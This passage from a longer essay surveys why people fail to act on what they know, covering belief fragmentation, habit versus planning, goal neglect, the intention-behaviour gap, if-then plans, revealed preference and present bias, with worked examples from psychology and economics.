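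We might try to fix the theory by requiring people to respect only obvious implications. If A obviously implies B, for example, then nobody should think A more probable than B. But suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, that A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Writing q for the person's confidence in each statement, the requirement gives:

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if it is far from obvious that the first statement implies the last. Many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps. Anyone whose single set of probabilities respects each step therefore also respects the result of the whole proof, even if they have never thought of it.

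Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading logical knowledge over the rows of the table. A competent person has to respect an obvious implication only in situations where they are attending to the statements it connects. In their example, someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is equivalent to saying that it is sunny and it is windy, but not both. If Watson glances at it and gives it a 30% chance, the bet seems worth 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he works through the sentence piece by piece, he gains a little more logical information at each step, until he sees that the sentence can't be true and declines the bet.

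Elga and Rayo treat stopping to think as one of Watson's options, with an expected value like any other. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, because working out whether to think also takes thought. At some point he has to pick an option without first working out whether to think more.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks that fragmentation is still too crude to explain such failures. He describes himself making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain the mistake afterwards by pointing out that the bishop can move to a certain square, that this leaves two replies, and that each reply allows a particular mate. He would already know each of these facts. A player can easily combine two or three such facts and act on the result, but can't combine seven or eight, and dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't explain why the number matters.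 Schwarz adds that people may also fail because they have the information in the wrong format, or because their memory indexes it badly.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* likewise distinguishes fragmentation from a second approach to limited access. The difference affects which remedy would work. If someone had said "the power's out" as Egan's friend reached the stairs, the friend would have turned round. Reminding Schwarz how bishops move would not have saved his game, since he had not forgotten. He needed more time or more skill at looking ahead.

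### What complete integration would cost

Nobody could avoid all these failures by checking every belief against every other. Suppose a person holds beliefs such as "if the power is out, the computer won't start", built from 100 basic claims that are each true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one combination of true and false claims makes every belief true. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion every second could take 40 trillion years.

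Computer scientists call this the Boolean satisfiability problem, and it is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most experts doubt that one exists. Methods better than brute force solve many large practical cases quickly, so NP-completeness doesn't show that a mind must be inconsistent. But no known method is guaranteed to keep a large set of beliefs consistent with a reasonable amount of computation.

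Checking beliefs two at a time takes much less computation. With 10,000 beliefs there are about 50 million pairs, which a computer could check easily. But this check would have missed the inconsistency in Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, because any two of the three can be true together. He had to consider all three at once to catch the mistake, and 10,000 beliefs make about 167 billion groups of three.

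An agent can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still not know what to do. A chess player who knows the rules and sees the board has, in principle, all the information that determines the best move. But if each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30⁸, or roughly 656 billion, possible sequences for the next four moves by each player. Strong players consider a tiny fraction of these, and their strength comes largely from considering the right ones.

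People also have to be selective about which ordinary knowledge they bring to mind. Elga and Rayo cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that creatures like us need a small short-term memory that we can search quickly, and rules of thumb for what to bring into it. Egan gives the example of driving around Baltimore, where he has no use for what he knows about the streets of New Brunswick. Something would be wrong only if the New Brunswick streets came to mind instead. Any rule of thumb for choosing what to retrieve will sometimes leave out something that matters, so anyone who makes decisions in a reasonable time will have some failures like the one on the stairs.

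### Why people don't pursue their goals strategically

In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Anna Salamon extends this line of thought from single mistakes to the way people run their lives. She takes up another contributor's example of a man whose only ambition is to be a great comedian and who decides to prepare by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. To explain such choices, she compares them to an eight-year-old's failure on a calculus test. We don't need fear of success to explain the child's failure, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. She argues that most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work.

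Salamon says that even for goals they talk about constantly, people don't automatically ask what exactly they are trying to achieve or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They also don't automatically find out how others did it, test methods that are new to them, or put most of their effort into what works best. Instead they act from habit or convenience, or remember the goal and do something that feels connected with it, as when an aspiring comedian watches cartoons.

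She also thinks that the part of us that reasons in words has only weak control over the part that moves us to act. She can understand that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her and still be afraid of it, or that ice cream is unhealthy and still want it. Walking across the floor often enough would lessen the fear, but people don't automatically set out to train themselves this way.

This account is plausible, but it rests on examples and introspection. Salamon is guessing when she estimates that perhaps 5% of people can see the usefulness of such habits when someone points them out. Some of her examples also involve ignorance. A person who trains for years "to make money" without comparing salaries may not know that another career pays better. In that case, choosing the lower-paying career is not a failure to act on knowledge. Failing to compare salaries could be one, if the person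 knows that a few hours of research would help.

### Separate by default or by reward

Salamon's *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010) distinguishes two ways knowledge gets cut off from decisions. One is accidental. When we learn something, we can't update every belief it bears on. Someone who understands that there are no ghosts may still be nervous in a haunted house, and someone who learns a rule of logic may go on failing puzzles that call for it. People also keep working towards a subgoal after it has stopped serving the original goal.

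The other kind persists because it is rewarding. People who feel good when they believe their friends approve of them tend to pick up habits of thought that protect this belief, such as asking for criticism only from people likely to praise them. If a subject is painful, they may avoid it altogether. Someone who has put off paying a bill feels guilty when they remember it, so they think about it less, and the longer they leave it, the worse the next reminder feels.

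The unpaid bill is hard to classify as a problem of integration or of values. The person wants to pay it, but the knowledge that it is due doesn't reach their plans for the day, which looks like a failure of integration. However, it doesn't reach those plans because the person wants to avoid feeling guilty, which is a matter of values. Egan's friend had no such motive and would have welcomed a reminder, but someone with an overdue bill may leave the envelope unopened.

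Another LessWrong contributor argued that we are too quick to suspect a motive, because pieces of knowledge start out separate. The contributor's main example was an informal survey in which two students telephoned 30 people and asked what would happen to a pen dropped on the Moon. It falls, though more slowly than on Earth, but only 47% said so. The students reminded people who got it wrong that they had seen films of astronauts walking on the Moon, and asked why the astronauts didn't fall off. About 20% of them changed their answer, and about half said the astronauts were wearing heavy boots.

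The contributor also almost chose the wrong answer, but then remembered the astronauts. Nobody has a reason to deceive themselves about the Moon's gravity. The contributor concluded that the two pieces of knowledge had never been connected, because subjects have far too many possible connections for anyone to try them all.

The survey is weak evidence for this, since at most 16 people got the question wrong and 20% of them is about three. Readers also pointed out that the question suggested wrong answers, such as the pen floating away. The people who talked about heavy boots probably didn't understand gravity, so they had no knowledge to connect. The few who changed their answers are better examples, because they were only reminded of what they had already seen on film.

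Egan gives a more general reason to think that separation is normal. If every new fact updated all of a person's fragments, the fragments would grow more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone came to have them. Salamon could accept this, since she allows that some separation is accidental. The open question is how much of it is accidental and how much persists because it spares people something.

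### Barriers that limit damage

Salamon recommended breaking down these barriers, for instance by putting evidence and goals into plain, concrete terms that more of the mind responds to. A LessWrong user called rwallace had already warned against this, arguing that the divisions in a mind stop one false belief from ruining everything else, much as a warship's compartments stop one hole from sinking it. Salamon herself gave the example of a person who believes in heaven and hell but seldom thinks about them, and so lives much like anyone else. If that person took the expected consequences seriously, the fear of hell might govern everything they did.

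Egan had made a similar case in *Seeing and believing* (2008). People can't help forming some beliefs in unreliable ways. If such a belief stays in one fragment, it misdirects only part of what they do, and a better-supported belief can guide the rest. Contradictory beliefs also pose a logical danger, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Lewis pointed out that a person who never draws conclusions from a mixture of conflicting fragments is safe from this.

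Whether a barrier is worth having depends on how reliable the belief is and how much harm it would do if it were false. Suppose using a belief in a new kind of decision gains 1 point if the belief is true and loses 10 if it is false. On average, using it gains 0.45 points if there is a 5% chance that it is false, but loses 1.2 points if the chance is 20%. The break-even chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so someone could reasonably hold a belief with 85% confidence and still keep it out of such decisions.

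Salamon agreed that removing barriers can be risky, but she thought most of her readers could avoid the harm. She attributed the harm to letting a new claim overwrite what a person already knows, as when someone lets a simple theory of evolutionary psychology replace their own experience of dating. She advised weighing the new claim alongside the old intuitions, without deciding beforehand that the intuitions are wrong. She also suggested asking what most people would do, or what one would have done with the barriers still up, and doing that if it seems likely to turn out better.

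This would prevent many of the worst cases, but it gives up some of what she hoped to gain. Letting everything one knows count at once is the hard part of integration, and people will often do it badly. Falling back on what most people would do is also a barrier, although a person puts it up knowingly and can take it down. One of her readers did something like this after they stopped believing in God. They kept their old ethics until they had good reasons to change particular parts, and eventually gave up only the parts that had depended on their religious beliefs.

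## Why people who know the rule and mean to follow it do not

Egan's friend would have stayed downstairs if the power cut had come to mind. People also make mistakes when they can easily recall what they need to know, because something else controls what they do. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe someone who gets up meaning to pay the bills online, opens the browser, sees an email that needs answering, and does not pay the bills.

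Psychologists call this a capture error, in which a more practised action replaces a similar one the person intended. Most capture errors do little harm, but Roca and colleagues mention two police officers who claimed to have shot a suspect when they meant to use a taser.

### Habit and planning

A common explanation is that people have two ways of selecting an action, which can lead to different choices. Learning theorists call them goal-directed and habitual control. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2021) says this distinction roughly matches the one between controlled and automatic behaviour.

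A planning system learns what each action leads to. When it has to choose, it looks ahead to the outcomes and compares what they are worth now, much as expected utility theory recommends. A habit system learns only how well each action has turned out in a given situation. It stores one number for the action and nothing about where the number came from. A standard rule for updating that number is:

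Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action available in s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The bracket is how much better or worse things went than the stored value predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the system adds to the old value.

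Suppose a rat presses a lever for a sugar pellet worth 10, nothing else follows, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The stored value of pressing rises from 0 to 1 after the first press, to 1.9 after the second, and to about 8.8 after the twentieth. Then the rat eats some pellets elsewhere, falls ill, and comes to loathe them, so a pellet is now worth −5. A planner can combine the facts that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad, and stop pressing at once. The habit system's value is still 8.8, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. It would take ten more presses, each followed by a pellet, to bring that value below zero.

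Habits are useful because an agent can look up a stored value in one step instead of searching ahead as a chess player does. An agent with both a habit system and a planning system needs a way to choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the agent follows the system whose estimate is less uncertain.

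Early in learning, the planner is usually more reliable because it makes better use of limited experience. One new fact about an outcome changes its estimate for every action that leads there, while the habit system has to pass the same information back one step at a time, over many repetitions. With practice, the habit system's estimates become reliable, but the planner still has to take shortcuts when it looks several steps ahead, and these leave some error however much it has learned. Suppose the planner's estimate is typically off by 2, and the habit system's by 6 divided by the square root of the number of trials. The errors are equal after nine trials, and habit takes over from the tenth.

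The proposal also explains why some actions stay under the planner's control. Rats with two levers that deliver different foods tend to keep planning even after long training. Daw, Niv and Dayan attribute this to the harder task, which gives the habit system less practice with each action. An action just before the reward, such as going to the food tray, also tends to stay goal-directed, because the planner has to look only one step ahead.

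On this account, a sensible way of sharing control can produce a gap between knowing and doing. Following the more reliable system works well until something changes suddenly after a long stable period. This happens to Ben, who drives towards a closed bridge. The usual turning has a high stored value after years of successful mornings, and one email does not lower it.

### Testing for habit by spoiling the reward

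Someone watching a rat press a lever can't tell which system is responsible, since both favour pressing while the pellets are good. Experimenters tell the two apart by making the reward worthless, a procedure called devaluation. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, let hungry rats earn sugar pellets with either 100 or 500 presses of a lever. Then, with no lever present, he gave them pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until they refused the pellets. Finally, he returned them to the lever and delivered no pellets.

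The rats that had pressed 100 times before pressed much less than rats that still liked the pellets. The rats that had pressed 500 times pressed about as much as if they still liked them. The last stage has to leave out the pellets, because a rat that tasted one after pressing could lower the stored value directly. The test also rules out the simplest explanation from values, that the 500-press rats still wanted the pellets, because they had stopped eating them.

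The evidence in people is less consistent. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Volunteers trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people keep responding for outcomes that had lost their value.

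Habits that people already have may be easier to detect in an experiment than habits formed in a few days. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. The surroundings seem to have triggered the eating, which is consistent with the formula because it stores a separate value for each situation.

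An old rule can also interfere with a new one within minutes. Roca and colleagues had 101 healthy adults repeat lists of digits in order, then switch to repeating them backwards. Some lists, such as 2-8-8-2, are the same in both directions, and the researchers expected these to bring the old rule back to mind and cause mistakes on the next list. When this switch and two later rule changes were taken together, people made more errors on lists that followed one of these than on ordinary lists. But the difference was clear in only one of the three tasks, and the wrong answers did not always follow the old rule.

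In one case, a healthy lawyer of 70 spent a minute naming words that began with "p", then had a minute to name animals beginning with any letter. She named eight animals in the first half-minute, came to one that began with "p", and went back to listing "p" words that weren't animals.

### Goal neglect

In 1996 the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues described people who ignored part of a task that they had understood and could still explain. They called this goal neglect. Their letter-monitoring task takes about eight seconds a trial, and Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, describe it in detail:

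1. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear on a screen for one second.
2. After a pause, ten pairs of characters appear, one pair at a time, with one character on each side. Each pair stays for a fifth of a second, and an equally short gap follows it. The participant reads aloud any letters on the chosen side and ignores digits.
3. A plus or minus sign flashes in the centre for a fifth of a second. Plus means watch the right from now on and minus means watch the left, whichever side the participant has been watching.
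4. Three more pairs appear, and the last two are letters.

On half the trials, the sign means that people should keep watching the same side, so someone who ignores it gets only those trials right.

Participants have to explain the signs correctly before they begin. Elisa and colleagues also put pieces of paper marked PLUS and MINUS on the matching sides of the desk. In Duncan's original study, some people kept reading from the same side as if the sign had never appeared, yet at the end they could still say what it meant.

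The sign is itself a reminder and appears on every trial, whereas Egan's friend had nothing to bring the power cut to mind. Participants also learned the whole task only a few minutes earlier, so their behaviour is not a habit of the kind that took Adams's rats 500 presses to form.

Neglect becomes more common as the instructions become more complex. Duncan's group found in 2008 that people were more likely to neglect a rule if the experimenter had described more other rules at the start, even when they knew they wouldn't need those rules in that part of the task. So the neglect doesn't come from how much a person has to do at the moment of acting. Duncan's explanation is that people have to turn instructions into a mental program that specifies which rule applies when. If there is too much to put into the program, people can still answer questions about some rules that never start to control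 their behaviour.

This explanation predicts when people will fail, unlike the claim that their beliefs are fragmented. For example, it predicts that a new employee will make more mistakes with three rules if a supervisor explains ten and adds that only those three matter today than if the supervisor explains only the three.

Duncan's original study found marked neglect in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, and the neurologist Alexander Luria had earlier described patients who could repeat an instruction without carrying it out. A theory by Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen, which Friedman and Robbins discuss, suggests why. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobes, maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal, and this pattern strengthens the pathways that serve the goal against more practised ones. For example, people need this help to say "green"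 when they see the word RED in green ink, because reading a word is more practised than naming its colour. On this theory, people without that help would fall back on automatic behaviour.

### How closely neglect follows fluid intelligence

Healthy people also neglect rules, more often if they score low on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) measured this link in 88 adults aged 19 to 65, with IQ scores from 76 to 139. Each participant learned two tasks, each with five rules for responding to pictures of animals or coloured shapes. The experimenter questioned them until they got every rule right, and tested their memory of the rules again at the end.

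The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly on fewer than 25% of the trials that called for it. People neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they described the rule correctly afterwards. So for nearly one rule in five, people remembered the rule but had rarely followed it. This may overstate neglect, because each display lasted only two seconds and someone who applied a rule too slowly would get the same score as someone who ignored it.

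Performance on the rules correlated with fluid intelligence at r = 0.57, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation. Allowing for measurement error raises the estimated correlation to 0.69. Four other tests of short-term memory, including repeating digits and remembering words while doing sums, correlated less strongly with fluid intelligence, at 0.35 to 0.45. The difference was statistically significant for all of them except memory of positions on a board.

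When Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that a participant had failed to describe at the end, the correlation was still 0.57. So the people with lower scores were not doing worse simply because they had forgotten more of the rules.

In a later study, Elisa and colleagues gave the letter-monitoring task to 66 adults, mostly young, all of whom could repeat the rules between blocks. Performance did not correlate significantly with IQ (r = 0.17 for fluid IQ). It was related to inattention, measured by a questionnaire on how distractible, forgetful and disorganised participants felt they were. Inattention accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores beyond what IQ, hyperactivity and impulsivity explained. This doesn't refute Duncan's result, since the sample was narrower and the researchers' analysis could not rule out a link with IQ, but it suggests that a person can reason well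 and still be prone to neglect.

If the prefrontal cortex keeps goals active, stimulating it might reduce neglect. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, tested this on 26 adults aged 19 to 35. They applied magnetic pulses to the left prefrontal cortex for 20 minutes on one day, and on another day they angled the coil so that the pulses had no effect. Participants then did the letter-monitoring task. After adjusting for age and reasoning ability, they reported that real stimulation improved performance on trials where the sign meant changing sides (F = 8.68, p = 0.007), mainly among people who reasoned well.

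The unadjusted scores give little support to this. On the trials that required a change of side, people averaged 88% after real stimulation and 87% after the sham. If good reasoners improved, the others must on the whole have gained nothing or become worse, because the average hardly changed. Both averages were also high, so these participants seldom neglected the sign. The experiment is compatible with Duncan's theory but is weak evidence that stimulation reduces neglect.

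### From intention to behaviour

Participants in these experiments have no obvious reason to disobey the rules, but keeping an everyday resolution takes time and effort. Psychologists usually study such resolutions by asking people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise five times a week, and finding out later whether they did.

Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. That corresponds to about 17% of the variation in how much people exercise. Correlations in individual samples ranged from about zero to 0.77.

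Some of the remaining variation has nothing to do with a failure to use knowledge. Someone may miss her evening run, for example, because her employer changed her shift. The correlation was only 0.18 in the two low-income samples, compared with 0.46 in middle-income samples. Two samples are too few to settle much, but a weaker correlation is plausible because people with little money may have less time and fewer places to exercise.

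The gap comes almost entirely from people who mean to act and don't. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite figures for physical activity in which 54% of those who intended to be active were not, while only 3% of those with no such intention were. They also reanalysed data from almost 1,000 adults who had rated their intention to do the recommended amount of exercise over the next month:

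| Intention (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Share who reported doing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 7 | 51% |

Even among people who chose the highest rating, about half fell short. The standard was strict, since someone who exercised enough in three weeks out of four counted as a failure. But people reported their own behaviour, and self-reports make the link between intention and behaviour look stronger than it is. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, intention and a sense of control over the behaviour together explained 26% of the variation in self-reported physical activity, but only 12% when researchers measured the activity objectively.

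A correlation can't show that an intention caused a behaviour, since people who already exercise, for example, tend to intend to exercise. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the intentions of one group and comparing it with another. According to a review that Yang and colleagues cite, programmes that raised intentions to exercise by 0.45 standard deviations raised exercise by only 0.15. The average person in the programme ended up with a stronger intention than 67% of the comparison group, but exercised more than just 56% of them. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) report in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* that, across many kinds of behaviour, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a change of about a third of a standard deviation in behaviour.

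Conner and Norman contrast these experiments with the correlational studies. Expressed as correlations, the experimental effects on behaviour are between 0.08 and 0.18, while intention and behaviour correlate at 0.40 to 0.48. This comparison understates the influence of intentions, because the experiments changed them by only part of a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.41 for exercise were entirely causal, raising intention by 0.45 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.41 × 0.45 = 0.18, which is close to the observed 0.15. Intentions seem to have a moderate influence on behaviour, about as much as the correlations suggest.

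### If-then plans

People are more likely to act on an intention if they decide in advance when and where they will do so. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y" an implementation intention. In one study that Wieber and colleagues describe, participants formed the goal of collecting a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria. Only 50% of those with just the goal collected the coupon, compared with 80% of those who had also planned when, where and how they would do it.

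The plan seems to make the situation easier to notice and to tie the action to it, so that noticing the situation prompts the action. The participants who had planned were quicker to recognise words describing the place in their plan, and this difference statistically accounted for their greater success with the coupon. In another experiment, people planned to press a button especially fast when they saw the made-up word "avenda". Afterwards, showing them "avenda" for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, made them recognise the word "press" faster.

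Such a plan is in effect a deliberate habit, formed without hundreds of repetitions. A cue in the surroundings sets off the behaviour, as the browser icon does for the person who meant to pay the bills, but the person has chosen the behaviour beforehand. If so, plans should help people who find it hard to keep a goal in mind on their own. Wieber and colleagues cite studies in which plans helped patients with frontal-lobe damage respond faster to a chosen signal and helped older adults with low fluid intelligence remember to check their blood pressure.

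The size of the benefit is less certain. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's original 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies and more than 8,000 people found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with a plan does better than 74% of people without one. Most of the comparison groups had already formed the goal, so the effect came from the plan. Later meta-analyses of specific behaviours mostly found smaller effects. For exercise, the effect was 0.31 at the end of the programme and 0.24 at a later follow-up, and for eating less unhealthy food it was 0.29.

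Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer have since gathered 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* (2024). They found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

Large trials outside the laboratory have found smaller effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) covers 24 trials of a method in which people imagine reaching a goal, think of the main obstacle in themselves or their circumstances, and make an if-then plan to deal with it. The average effect was 0.34, or 0.24 after correcting for small or negative results that researchers had probably left unpublished. Two trials in online courses had 13,909 of the 15,907 participants, and their effects were 0.09 and 0.06.

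These trials differ from the coupon study in several ways that could weaken a plan. People wrote their plans alone at a screen, chose their own obstacles and remedies, and needed weeks of work to finish a course. Trials in which an experimenter guided participants in person had an average effect of 0.47. But many of those were small and relied on self-reports, so part of their advantage may not be real.

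A plan may also not be enough if nobody checks whether it is working. In Yang and colleagues' statistical model of the exercise studies, plans had no significant direct link with exercise. They were linked to it only through action control, which means keeping the goal in mind, monitoring one's own behaviour and making an effort. However, only six of the 109 samples measured action control.

### Whether the intentions were strong enough

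These figures may overstate how often people fail to do what they want. Ticking a box on a questionnaire is easy, and many of the intentions in these studies may have been weak. Someone who rates her intention to exercise at 5 out of 7 may mean only that it would be nice. If she then spends her evenings with friends because she values their company more, she has acted on her values and has not failed by her own standards.

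Conner and Norman think that much of the intention-behaviour gap reflects differences in intention strength. They define a strong intention as one that lasts and has an impact, including on behaviour. Taken alone, that definition would make it trivially true that strong intentions lead to action, so the claim needs measures of strength that don't depend on what people later do. Such measures exist, including how sure people are of their intentions. In two studies, intentions people were sure about correlated with behaviour at 0.64, and those they were less sure about at 0.41.

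The stability of an intention matters even more. Across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed the same between two measurements and 0.27 for people whose intentions changed. Some people whose intentions changed no longer intended to exercise by the time they failed to do so, so they were not ignoring a current intention. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, or may have abandoned a resolution too easily, which Holton calls weakness of will. Present bias may also have shifted their preferences as the effort came closer.

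Some people may also state an intention before they have thought about how much they care. In a study of sports-centre attendance, asking people how much they would regret not exercising made their intentions better predictors of what they did. In a similar study of cancer screening, the question about regret had this effect only when it came before the question about intention, presumably because people then took the regret into account in their answer.

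Weak or changing intentions can't explain everything, though. A correlation of 0.60 still leaves 64% of the variation unexplained, and about half of the people with the highest rating in Conner and Norman's reanalysis fell short. Conner and Norman also cite an experiment in which people gave priority to one or two of the things they intended to do. The participants did more of those things and no less of the others they had intended. If they had already been making the best use of their time by their own standards, they should have had to give something up to do more. They may have given up sleep or leisure, which the researchers didn't measure.

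The coupon study is better evidence that some people fail to do what they want, because both groups had the same goal and the task took almost no effort. Making a plan raised the share who succeeded by 30 percentage points. Unless planning also made people want the coupon more, at least 30 in every 100 wanted it enough to pick it up but would have missed it without a plan.

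## When people's values explain the gap

It is odd for someone who wants a coupon to leave it behind when collecting it on the way to lunch takes almost no effort. But running takes an hour and hurts, so when someone who says they ought to run stays on the sofa, the simplest explanation is that they know its benefits and prefer to stay on the sofa.

Economists have a general reason to favour this kind of explanation. In an approach called revealed preference, they infer what people want from what they choose. Choosing one thing means giving up another, but people can say they value something without giving anything up. By this reasoning, someone who expects rain but leaves the umbrella at home must mind carrying it more than they say, or mind getting wet less.

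### Inability or unusual preference

In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) extends this reasoning to people who seem unable to control what they do. He builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain choices by preferences (what a person wants) and constraints (what limits what they can do). Flu tightens a person's constraints, since they can't walk as fast or as far. Caplan argues that most mental disorders change only what people want. On his account, an alcoholic has an unusually strong preference for alcohol and will risk a job or a marriage to satisfy it. He describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety, and remarks that boys with ADHD aren't accused of forgetting to play video games.

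Many alcoholics say they want to stop drinking. Caplan replies that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid blame and punishment. In a post for Econlib (2018), he compares "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else. He also doesn't think brain research could refute him, since we wouldn't conclude that being a nun is an illness if nuns turned out to have distinctive brain chemistry.

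Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on distrusting persuasive arguments, agrees with the point about brains in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), but he rejects the division between preferences and constraints. His example, which he repeats in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), compares Alice, who has always had trouble concentrating, with Bob, who has the flu. This week both want to work long hours and stay active afterwards, but both call in sick and lie in bed. Caplan would say that Alice has different preferences and Bob has a tighter constraint.

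Caplan can answer that Bob's top running speed has fallen and Alice's may not have. But that doesn't explain why Bob missed a day of desk work. He could probably have gone in if his job had depended on it, but he stayed in bed because the flu made getting up so unpleasant. If that counts as a constraint, whatever makes concentrating unpleasant for Alice may count as one too. If it doesn't, part of having the flu is a change in preferences. Caplan has shown that people say "can't" too readily, but we can't tell from his two categories whether Alice's problem is a constraint or a preference.

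The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection, that even if we can describe behaviour in terms of preferences and constraints, this may not be the best way to understand it. Caplan replied in *Mental Illness and Behaviorism* that strange preferences usually fit the facts better than illness does, though he doesn't deny that mental illness exists.

Revealed preference has more trouble with people whose choices conflict. Suppose a man pays for a clinic on Monday to stop drinking, then buys whisky on Friday. We can't dismiss his wish to stop as mere talk, because he paid for the clinic. Caplan allows that a theory of conflicting selves might fit a moderate drug user who wants to quit. He thinks it doesn't fit a committed addict who wants only to be left alone, and he is right that such an addict has no gap to explain, at least by the addict's own standards. The man who paid for the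 clinic does have a gap, and to explain it by his values we need a theory of how they change between Monday and Friday.

### Present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, with each extra day of delay reducing a reward's value by the same proportion. Someone who does this never changes their mind just because time has passed. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example in which most people would. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most of us are inclined to put the work off until 15 April.

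They call this tendency present bias and describe it with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, a lecture by one of the economists who developed the idea, writes it like this:

U_t = u_t + β × (δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here U_t is the value of a course of action to the person at time t, and u_t is how good or bad things are for them at that time. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and β reduces the weight of everything in the future. If β is 1, the person discounts at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, the unpleasant part of an action weighs more against its later benefits when the time comes to act.

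Suppose the effort of exercising lowers a woman's well-being by 6 now, and the benefits raise it by 8 a day later. Her β is 0.6 and she has no other discounting, so δ is 1. Staying at home is worth 0.

Exercise today = −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2

Exercise tomorrow = 0.6 × (−6 + 8) = +1.2

She stays at home and plans to exercise tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the figures are the same, so she puts it off for another day. She may never exercise, although she means to every time. Each day she does what is best by the values she has that day, and she hasn't forgotten anything or misjudged the benefits.

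The formula also predicts which plans she will drop. She will plan any session that costs less than 8, but go only if it costs no more than 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If the cost is above 4.8 but below 8, she plans to go and doesn't. She never exercises without planning to, which fits the finding that far more people intend to be active and fail than are active without intending to be.

Laibson reports several experiments in which preferences reversed in this way. In one, 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate when choosing for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate when choosing for the same day. In another, very thirsty volunteers could have some juice immediately or twice as much five minutes later, and 60% took the smaller amount. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% took the smaller amount. The extra wait was five minutes in both cases, so a constant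 discount rate can't explain the difference.

How much present bias explains depends on its size, and estimates differ widely. An experiment in which people scheduled tedious work gave a β of 0.927. At that value, exercising today would be worth −6 + 0.927 × 8, or about +1.4, so the woman would go. She would drop only plans that took between 7.4 and 8 units of effort. Laibson and colleagues estimated a β of about 0.51 from Americans' savings and credit-card debts. At that value, she would drop any plan that took more than about 4 units.

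### People who see it coming

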